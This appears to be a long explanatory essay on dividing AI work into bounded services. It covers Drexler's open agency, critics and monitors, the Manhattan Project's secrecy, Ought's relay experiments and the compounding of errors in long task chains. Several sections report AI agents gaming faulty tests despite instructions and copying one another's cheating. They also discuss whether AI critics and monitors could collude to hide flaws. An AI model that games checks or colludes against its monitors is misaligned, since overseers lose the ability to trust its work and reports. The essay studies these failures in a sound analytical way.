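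The factory project compares well with the case of the borrower who took out ten loans. The directors choose the sequence of steps, although AI wrote the options. They and the monitors can see the whole project, the critics examine complete plans as well as single steps, and the directors can stop the work at any stage. But the arrangement would work just as well if the directors wanted a missile factory. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that his approach shifts attention from what AI systems might choose to do to what people might choose to do with them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he wrote that even perfectly behaved AI would not make the world safe, because the people who deploy it could be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious.

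### The plan maker is a service too

Drexler warned that in an open agency "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A model of unlimited ability could fill any or all of the roles. He puts the difficult thinking in the planning role, rather than hiding it among weak parts as in the schemes that Benson-Tilsen compared to a shell game. The design therefore still includes the skill that Yudkowsky considered dangerous.

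Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, pressed this point in the comments on Shah's summary. Dai asked why being bounded would keep a service asked to plan a cure for cancer from writing a plan that deceives people or causes human extinction. A time limit restricts how long the service thinks, but a plan written in an hour may take decades to carry out and affect everybody. People could read and reject such a plan, but Dai imagined somebody in a hurry removing the parts meant for human readers, so that the service wrote plans for machines to carry out directly.

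Shah conceded that he had misstated his view. Any drive to acquire resources would now be in the plan, one level above the service that wrote it. He felt this would be easier to deal with because people can read a plan and check whether they approve of it, though he couldn't fully explain this intuition. He could imagine such checks becoming standard practice.

Drexler accepted that people could use services to make a dangerous agent, and wrote in 2019 that a full range of services could include building a superintelligent one. He expected other services to be ready to contain it by then, with far more resources for gathering intelligence and planning a response. Dai doubted that the defenders would get this head start, because somebody might assemble an agent as soon as the necessary services existed. Shah suspected Drexler would say that such an agent wouldn't be much more capable than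 the services it came from. Dai wondered why, in that case, the report discussed special defences against it at such length. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought responsible organizations might well develop the services first, but called this one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

The head start matters because these defences are Drexler's alternative to a pivotal act. He wants systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, which would be a decisive outcome without a single agent dominating the world. He admitted that this might require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve. An open agency can plan and build the defences, but it can't make rival governments accept them.

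### Would a single agent do better?

People might not use an open agency if something simpler worked better. Shah expected services to come first and unified agents to outperform them later at most tasks. He cited computer vision and language, where systems trained end to end, on the whole job at once, had beaten systems whose designers specified each stage.

Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He used his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising it as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

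In emails that Shah published in part, Drexler replied that a unified agent looks simpler only because its workings are hidden. An agent that designs a factory still has to interpret the request, draft a design, test it and compare it with others. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single agent avoids these steps. But when separate services carry them out, each receives only what the previous one passes on, so anything a written report leaves out is lost.

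Later developments gave each side some support. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, Barnett found that the report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many jobs. He had understood the report to describe an economy in which developers trained a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler noted in his retrospective that developers increasingly combine several components in one system and organize AI agents around particular tasks. In his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he suggested that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A general model may therefore take on many separate roles, which is compatible with an open agency but makes its parts more alike than the 2019 report led Barnett to expect.

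People may be the slowest part of an open agency. Drexler accepted that they would hand decisions to AI in missile defence and financial trading, where a delay of seconds can be harmful. He thought strategy was different because leaders have more time and the aims are less clear. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also offer people excellent options to choose from. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and those plans still allowed an immediate response.

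Many decisions in a long project fall between these extremes. Suppose a project has 100 steps that each take AI systems an hour, and people spend a day reviewing each result. The project takes about 104 days. With a review after every tenth step it takes about 14 days, and with no reviews it takes about four. A company that fears its rivals will be tempted to review less often long before it considers abolishing reviews.

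Ngo thought the pressure would go further. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company no longer needs a chief executive. It might then join the services into one system with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others. Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority. He is probably right that few will resign, but a chief executive can keep the job while approving every recommendation unchanged.

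Ngo also worried about the overseer that combines the services for a new project. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for years, so it would be much less bounded than the services it directed. It could also use them for goals of its own. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. Whether that works depends on how well the overseer's job can be divided, which was the original disagreement.

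None of this shows that people couldn't build an open agency. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, describes his recent writing as a map of what people could build, not a prediction and not quite a recommendation. On that reading, the objection that competitors may choose something else doesn't defeat his case, but the case would show that a safer option exists without giving much reason to expect anyone to take it.

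### Can people judge the plans they choose among?

The directors of the heat pump company would rely heavily on AI critics. Drexler's safeguard is that the directors can reject any plan that isn't well explained. In a later comment, Drexler conceded that humans can't necessarily interpret something just because it is in human language. He thought proposals needed to be interpretable, but was less concerned about the processes that produce them. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that a written plan is not enough by itself, and expected unified systems to write out their plans too, in which case openness would not distinguish Drexler's design from theirs.

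Dai complained that the 2019 report, at more than 200 pages, spent only three short paragraphs on how people themselves might go wrong. Shah was more hopeful and suggested services that would look for people's blind spots or predict how disruptive a new technology would be. Dai asked how anyone would build the second service, since history offers few examples to train on and new technologies may not resemble them. Shah said he didn't have a detailed answer.

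Dai's underlying worry was that the services that make people safer may be among the hardest to build, and so may arrive after the services that create the danger. The directors would get good advice about flooding, because there are records of many past floods. They might get much poorer advice about a product that nobody has sold before, and their critics might not know how poor it was.

### Could the parts collude?

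The arrangement fails if the critics and monitors mislead the directors. A common objection is that very capable AI systems would collude, so a critic would keep quiet about a flaw that another system had planted. In the 2019 report, Drexler replied by looking for conditions under which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a completely selfish system. He reprinted this reply in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

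Drexler's answer starts from the fact that a conspiracy is fragile if any one of many critics can expose it. It is more fragile if the systems have different histories and opposed aims, and can communicate only through a few limited channels. It is also more fragile if each system makes a single decision, sees little of what the others do, and knows little about the wider situation. Drexler thought developers would want most of these features anyway, since a varied group of critics catches more mistakes.

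How much the critics add depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose five critics each miss a tenth of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, only one serious flaw in 100,000 will get past all five. But if none of them can recognize a certain kind of flaw, and that kind makes up 2 percent of the total, at least 2 percent will get through, and adding more critics of the same kind won't lower that figure. Critics based on one general model may well miss the same flaws.

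Listening to every dissenter has a drawback too, because some objections will be mistaken. If each of the five independently objects to a tenth of good plans, about 41 percent of good plans will draw at least one objection, and the directors will have to decide which objections to believe.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

AI systems can also go wrong together without conspiring. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

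Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. There, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

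Not every model picked up the habit, and it did not always last. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the study doesn't establish how often cheating spreads this way in ordinary work.

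These agents didn't need to conspire, because each could cheat successfully whatever the others did. The table compares their situation with the one Drexler recommends.

| | Drexler's conditions against collusion | Vaid's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Many | Usually teams, with up to 256 agents in a network |
| Effect of one dissenter | The whole scheme fails | Other agents can still cheat |
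| Variety | Different histories and opposed aims | Mostly one model in one role |
| Communication | A few limited channels | A shared record, or the work of six neighbours |
| View of others' actions | Limited | Agents could read others' code |

The results don't refute Drexler's argument about collusion, because most of the conditions differ, but they do show that preventing a conspiracy is not enough. A large group makes a secret harder to keep, but it also means more agents see a bad example. One wrongly approved step can make later agents more likely to cheat, so a planner can't assume that errors in a series are independent.

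One experiment came closer to an open agency by adding an AI reviewer that accepted or rejected each piece of work. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It was the same model as the agents that readily copied cheats in other experiments, which supports Drexler's view that a system's role can make it behave better. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats in the record were labeled as rejected.

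If the reviewer had judged those 59 new cheats with the same accuracy, it would probably have approved none of them. The final product would have been fairly safe, but a third of the workers would have wasted their effort. Drexler's advice to limit communication suggests fixing this by keeping rejected work out of the record. Vaid recommended testing this but had not yet done so.

The reviewer had an easier job than the critics of a factory plan, since it only had to recognize one kind of cheating in a short program. It also didn't see other reviewers approve bad work. Seeing that might have influenced it, just as seeing accepted cheats influenced the workers. Drexler distinguishes between using many copies of one system and using different systems that compete in opposed roles. Vaid did not test a group of rival critics from different developers.

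Honest agents' warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that nobody had yet labelled, 20 percent of the agents who saw both the cheat and the warning went on to cheat. When the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. A critic who objects before the directors approve a step may therefore do much more good than a monitor who finds the same fault afterwards.

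Similar behaviour has appeared outside Vaid's experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents spreading bad behaviour through a message board, though the agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that false results spread through the agents' shared library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 percent of the agents in that study acted as whistleblowers but had no tools to stop the others. Monitors in an open agency report to people who can stop the work, though this helps most if those people act before other agents have seen the bad result.

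## The Manhattan Project: workers who did not know what they were building

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It combined a vast number of limited jobs into a decisive weapon, whereas Drexler's open agency is mostly theoretical. Most of the workers did not know what their jobs were for. The secrecy lasted until 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

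### Half a million people

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists soon saw that a bomb might be possible, but the US government spent little on the idea for three years. In September 1942 the Army put General Leslie Groves, an engineer, in charge of the project. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, dates President Roosevelt's authorization of the full project to 28 December 1942.

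The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Workers left all the time and others took their places, so many more people took part than that. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used hiring records to estimate the total up to August 1945 at about 485,000. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, put the cost up to that date at $1.83 billion, roughly what the United States spent on the war in nine days. Most of the money went to three sites:

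| Site | Main work | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium, the other bomb material | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | 4% |

Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. The Manhattan Project needed both, though all its scientific work took only about 8 percent of the budget. The work that Groves could give to people who didn't know its purpose was mainly grind.

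### From Oak Ridge to Hiroshima

Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, the kind the Hiroshima bomb needed. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically identical. Workers at Oak Ridge used the difference in weight to separate the two, in three plants that fed one another. The figures are the highest ones in the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*:

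- At S-50, uranium passed through tall heated columns, and the lighter atoms gathered near the heat. This raised the count from seven in 1,000 to nine.
- At K-25, uranium gas passed through porous barriers, which let the lighter molecules through more readily. This raised it to as many as 230.
- At Y-12, magnets bent the paths of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bent more. This raised it to as many as 900.

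The uranium then went to Los Alamos. The bomb made from it worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another so that the two together were large enough to explode. Nobody had set off a uranium bomb before Hiroshima, as the test in New Mexico three weeks earlier used the plutonium design. The physicists trusted their calculation of how the parts would behave together.

Groves didn't plan this chain of plants from the start. He had expected K-25 to do most of the enrichment, but nobody could make a good enough barrier, so in the summer of 1943 he reduced its role to supplying Y-12. In December he shut down Y-12's first set of magnets because rust and dirt had short-circuited the coils. The following April, Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran Los Alamos, told him about promising Navy experiments with heated columns. Groves hadn't kept up with the Navy's work because Roosevelt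 had kept the Navy out of the project. He gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running, compared with 100 at the Navy's own plant. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, it took all three plants to produce enough uranium for a single wartime bomb.

A fixed list of tasks drawn up in 1942 would therefore have failed. The planners could keep changing the list because they could measure each batch of uranium. When a batch went from nine atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000 to 230, they could tell it was closer to what a bomb needed.

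Many of the people at the Y-12 controls were young women from high schools in east Tennessee, and each watched two panels. An operator could do this well without knowing the machine contained uranium.

### The rules of secrecy

The project limited access to information under a policy it called compartmentalization. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* sets out the policy's two basic rules. People could have only the secret information their jobs required. Staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

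Groves applied compartmentalization to objects as well as people. His officers divided up the plants' blueprints so that no one person would learn much from them. Suppliers were not allowed to make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. Officials gave workers at Y-12 a plausible but false account of what the plant did. When Bill Wilcox, a chemist there, asked at his job interview what he would be working on, he was told only that it was "Secret! Secret, secret, secret!", as he recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* He then spent his days handling uranium, which was codenamed "Tuballoy".

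The Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes Groves as "the only person knowledgeable about the entire project". Others knew its purpose, including Oppenheimer and the small Washington committees Groves reported to, but Groves had the widest view of how the parts fitted together. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) argues that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components.

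Most members of Congress voted money for the project without knowing what it was. In 1944 Groves's superiors told seven congressional leaders about it, because they needed at least $600 million for the next financial year and could no longer hide the spending in the Army's general budget. Early in 1945 Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, refused to approve more money until he learned what it was for. The Secretary of War and a fellow congressman persuaded him not to object in public by promising him a visit. In May he and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge and went home satisfied. Congress could have ended the series of tasks by refusing to pay, but almost none of its members knew they had that decision to make.

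### Two rooms and one wall

Groves believed that secrecy made people more efficient because it kept them to their own jobs. In *Los Alamos from Below* (Feynman, 1976), Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist on the project, recalled two cases where secrecy made people less efficient.

The first concerned safety at Oak Ridge. Staff there kept measuring the uranium-235 in their samples wrongly, even with instructions from Los Alamos, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and had not considered that it might explode until he asked.

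The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never contain that much in purified form. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Feynman recalled that a dangerous reaction in water might need only a hundredth as much uranium. Radiation from such a reaction could have killed anyone nearby, though there would not have been an atomic explosion like the one at Hiroshima.

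Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and Feynman found that the danger was worse than Segrè had realized. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so boxes on both sides have to be counted together. If 100 boxes can safely stand together and each room holds 60, someone who checks only one room will find nothing wrong, even though the total of 120 is over the limit. The lenders who each approved a $10,000 loan made the same kind of mistake.

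An officer wanted Feynman to give the staff rules to follow and leave out the physics. Feynman replied that people could not obey such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Rules alone could have achieved the simple remedies, which were to space out the boxes and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. But once the engineers knew the physics, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

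When Feynman came back to look over the new design, he couldn't read the blueprints. He pointed at a symbol he didn't recognize and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting to hear that it was a window. The two engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and told him that a stuck valve would be a problem. They found the fault themselves because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

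Feynman published these memories about 30 years later and clearly enjoyed telling them, so he may have embellished some details. The National Park Service's biography of him confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge.

### A computing group that learned its purpose

Feynman's other case was a group at Los Alamos that used IBM machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had picked clever recruits straight from high school and told them nothing, so they punched numbers into cards without knowing what they meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, and the group finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

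Feynman attributed all of the improvement to the explanation, but his own account includes other possible causes. The previous supervisor had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anybody. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours.

Knowing the purpose helped the group find a better way to correct errors, one that people who only knew how to punch numbers would probably not have thought of. An error on one card spread to the cards on either side of it with each cycle, so the group had previously gone back and started again. Now they ran a small deck of about ten cards through the machines to correct the affected part while the main deck of 50 kept going.

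Knowing the purpose of a calculation helped people improve it, but dividing the work into tiny tasks still sped it up once somebody had worked out the steps. Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman's colleagues tested the method with a room of women using mechanical calculators. One only added, another only cubed numbers, and each passed her card to the next. This was far faster than having each person do every step.

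### Where the project needed ideas

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists could discuss the project's problems openly. Only people with white badges, the highest clearance, could attend. Groves tolerated this exception to compartmentalization as long as the discussions stayed within the laboratory.

Scientists elsewhere resented the rules. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the rules meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that the project could have had a bomb 18 months sooner. He said nobody had put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

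His figure of 18 months is hard to verify, but Ord describes one delay of this kind. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, who ran the early American programme, filed his copy away, and by Ord's count the report took five months to reach Briggs's own scientists. This happened before Groves took over, so it is better evidence about hoarding information than about Groves's rules. James Franck, another physicist on the project, thought in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, though at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

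Secrecy also limited who could check whether the project was safe. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans and kill everyone on Earth. He and his colleagues did more calculations and satisfied themselves that it could not. Ord objects that nobody outside the project could review their work. He points out that a 1954 hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as Los Alamos scientists had predicted. Teller's group was right, but everyone else had to rely on a few people who also wanted the bomb to work.

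### Who could object?

Any civilian worker could quit, and many did. Builders at Hanford left or lost their jobs at an average rate of 20 percent a month. Wellerstein lists their reasons for resigning, which included illness, another job, poor working conditions and, for 2 percent, the pay. The listed reasons add up to 100 percent, and none is an objection to atomic weapons, which the builders had never heard of. Groves could replace workers who left, so one who guessed the truth and quit would have delayed the bomb very little.

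Scientists at Los Alamos did know they were building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up trying. He is usually remembered as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience, and the work continued without him.

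On 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had first been told the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. It also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached Truman. According to Ord, its main result was that Groves took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signatories.

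Roosevelt had decided in 1941 to keep the scientists out of policy decisions, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told them not to discuss policy at all. In June 1945 a panel that included Oppenheimer considered a harmless demonstration of the bomb, but concluded that no demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. Ord thinks excluding the scientists was a serious mistake, because they had thought far more about the consequences than the politicians had. With the scientists excluded, the people who understood the whole project could not affect how the bomb was used, and most of those who paid for the project didn't know it existed.

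### What Moscow knew

During the Manhattan Project, investigators looked into more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* took these figures from the project's declassified history. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, agents traced a series of alarming sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

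The project's security staff found no German spies. Secrecy may also have held the Germans back. German scientists had wrongly measured how well graphite slows neutrons, and Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish the correct measurement. The Germans had to rely instead on scarce heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so Szilard's caution may have made no difference.

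Agents of the Soviet Union, an ally, did much better. They sent Moscow a summary of the British report in September 1941. By early 1942 Moscow knew that the Americans were working on a bomb, two years before the leaders of Congress found out.

Compartmentalization limited what a single spy could take. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the parts he worked around, while Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, could describe the plutonium bomb as a whole. The Soviets had several sources, so they could combine partial information much as Groves did. Before 1943, Soviet physicists had considered only one way of arranging the uranium in a reactor, and it seemed to require enriched fuel. When spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, the physicists reconsidered and almost immediately found the better arrangement.

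Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Americans also revealed one of their most valuable secrets, that a bomb was possible, when they bombed Hiroshima. The Soviet government expanded its programme at once and tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians still dispute whether the American bombs alone ended the war, because the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces on the day of the Nagasaki bombing. The bombs didn't settle the contest with the Soviet Union that followed, since the American monopoly lasted only four years.

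### Apollo, in public

The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, also divided a large project into small jobs. About 400,000 people worked on it at its peak, and they all knew its goal because President Kennedy had announced it to Congress in 1961. A seamstress in Delaware who sewed spacesuits might have known as little about rocket engines as a Y-12 operator knew about neutrons, but she knew that an astronaut would wear the suit on the Moon and could die if a seam failed.

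Outsiders, too, could judge Apollo. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, congressional committees questioned NASA's managers in public. In 1970, as its budget shrank, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. Evidently, people can divide a huge project into narrow tasks without hiding its purpose from the workers.

Groves still had reason to keep the project secret. The United States wanted its rivals to watch Apollo, but announcing the bomb project in 1942 might have started the race that the scientists feared. Ord thinks that if the Germans had known how far the Americans had got, they would very probably have expanded their own bomb programme instead of cutting it back.

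### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that people can know how to achieve something decisive and lack only the labour. Yudkowsky's dilemma assumes that people would already have used any plan they could find for themselves. In 1941 the British had a fairly good plan for a bomb but couldn't spare the factories because they were fighting for survival. A much larger workforce made the bomb possible, and AI might supply the labour for some other plan that lacks it.

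The planners in 1942 had good reason to think their goal was physically possible. They could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, and although the British report put the cost of the plant at less than a fortieth of the real figure, its physics was sound. Nobody has a comparable calculation for stopping every other group from building dangerous AI. A planner could assign a million tasks towards that goal and find out only afterwards that together they hadn't achieved it.

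Groves gave the narrow jobs to workers who did not know what they were building, and the hard thinking to people who knew the purpose and could talk to one another. Someone who used AI for both would be giving it the work that Groves entrusted to Oppenheimer, which is the work that worried Yudkowsky.

Ord warns against using the bomb project to predict how AI will develop, since companies may lead the work and there is no world war to drive it. But he does draw a lesson about secrecy, that even an AI developer as secure as Los Alamos would probably see its key ideas reach rivals within about two months to two years. A developer that put off safety research until the end would then have almost no lead left to use for it.

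AI systems also differ from Groves's workers, who ate lunch together, sent letters home and quit, and a few of whom spied. An AI system that starts each task afresh may have only the information the planner gives it, and if it is obedient, it would not leave on moral grounds as Rotblat did. But a system trained on physics texts might recognize uranium under any codename, which few high-school graduates could have done in 1944. Groves also had to house his workers. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was the fifth-largest town in Tennessee and used a seventh of the country's electricity, and a newspaper columnist had already noticed the enormous building site in Washington state. AI needs power and buildings as well, but a planner who used it in place of people would have far fewer witnesses.

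## Chains of short tasks: human relay experiments and a million-step puzzle

Groves kept most of the hard thinking about the bomb among people who knew its purpose. Paul Christiano has proposed dividing up the thinking too. In iterated amplification, which he developed in the late 2010s, a person answers a hard question by asking assistants smaller questions, and those assistants can ask their own assistants even smaller ones.

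Suppose a town council wants to know whether to replace its buses with trams. The official in charge has 15 minutes and may ask five questions. She asks one assistant what the rails would cost and another how many people would stop driving to work. The first assistant also has 15 minutes and five questions, and might ask how much track the town needs. With four levels of assistants below the official, 781 people take part (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625). Together they spend about 195 hours on the problem, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

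In Christiano's scheme, the assistants are AI systems. Developers train an AI to answer as a person with assistants would, so that one system does the work of several people. They then give the person copies of that AI as assistants, train a new AI on the better answers that result, and repeat. Each AI learns only to answer questions the way a person with help would.

The scheme works only if people can break hard thinking into pieces that somebody can handle without seeing the rest. Ought, a non-profit research group, ran experiments between about 2018 and 2020 to test whether they can.

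### People who each saw one piece

Ought mostly used people in place of AI because the language models of the time were weak. In 2019, more than 60 people were taking part in its experiments. When Ought had models split up questions, they reached 30 percent accuracy on a standard set of complicated questions.

One experiment used a chain of people instead of a tree. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes programmers who took turns working on a math problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. Some parts of the problems suited this format well. A participant recalled that one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

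Most handovers take more time than that. Suppose one person could solve a problem in an hour, but each person in the relay spends six of their ten minutes reading the notes. That leaves four minutes for new work, so the relay needs 15 people and 150 minutes. If the notes take all ten minutes to read, nobody solves the problem, however many people join.

Ought (2020) also tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time, which is close to what the critics do in Drexler's open agency. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step, such as whether some quotations supported a smaller claim, and estimated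 how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the main claim passed only if every step did.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence could only guess. With the evidence, the judges accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so they were right 69 percent of the time. But Ought chose the method for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and it chose one that kept false acceptances low. Other methods gave 59 and 55 percent, little better than chance. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they tended to believe what they were shown.

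The mistakes are more instructive than the averages. One false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling them "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were older, since one had finished college. But the expert rebutting the claim could not fit the evidence into a short quotation because it was scattered through the text.

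In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The smaller claims were that the reviewer had stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Nothing showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the rebutter couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which can't show that something is missing.

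Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One review made it clear that a film was good by describing scene after scene with sympathy, but it had no single sentence calling the film good. A judge who sees only one sentence therefore misses a point that is immediately clear to someone who reads the whole paragraph.

Ought hoped that larger arguments with simpler steps would do better. Its data couldn't settle this, because arguments with one step and those with about four did almost equally well. When every step must pass, adding steps also gives judges more chances to reject a sound argument. If they wrongly reject a tenth of sound steps, a sound four-step argument passes 66 percent of the time, and a sound 20-step argument passes 12 percent of the time.

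### How errors add up

The same arithmetic applies to any chain in which one mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is

pⁿ.

If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, a worker could make only about one mistake per 1.4 million steps.

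METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has measured something similar for real work. It times skilled people on software tasks and records how often an AI completes the same tasks. An AI's 50 percent time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when METR expects the AI to succeed at it half the time. The AI usually finishes much faster than the person did, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs.

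Toby Ord, who also wrote the history of the bomb project quoted above, noticed a simple pattern in METR's early results. As Ord (2025) explained in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, they roughly fit a constant chance of failure for every minute that the task would take a person. An AI then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If its 50 percent horizon is h, it completes a task of length t with probability

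(1/2)^(t/h).

An AI with a one-day horizon therefore has a 50 percent chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance on Tuesday, so its chance of getting both days right is 25 percent. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon sharply. An AI that completes one-hour tasks half the time would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, 99 percent on tasks of up to 52 seconds, and 99.9 percent on tasks of about five seconds.

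A constant failure rate doesn't fit the data exactly. It implies that the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. One likely reason is that some tasks are harder for AI than others that take people just as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate over all these tasks is close to 50 percent, even though its results on most of them were consistent.

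That makes it hard to tell what happens inside a single task. Ord wrote in February 2026 that an AI's failure rate declines as a task goes on. But easy tasks last longest without a failure, so the average rate across tasks would fall even if the rate within each task stayed constant. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), time-horizon curves can't separate the two explanations, so researchers need to run the same task repeatedly.

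People also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, although the figures could also reflect a mixture of stronger and weaker workers. If recovery is the explanation, pⁿ underestimates the success rate of any chain in which somebody can notice a bad step and redo it.

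### How long a task can AI finish now?

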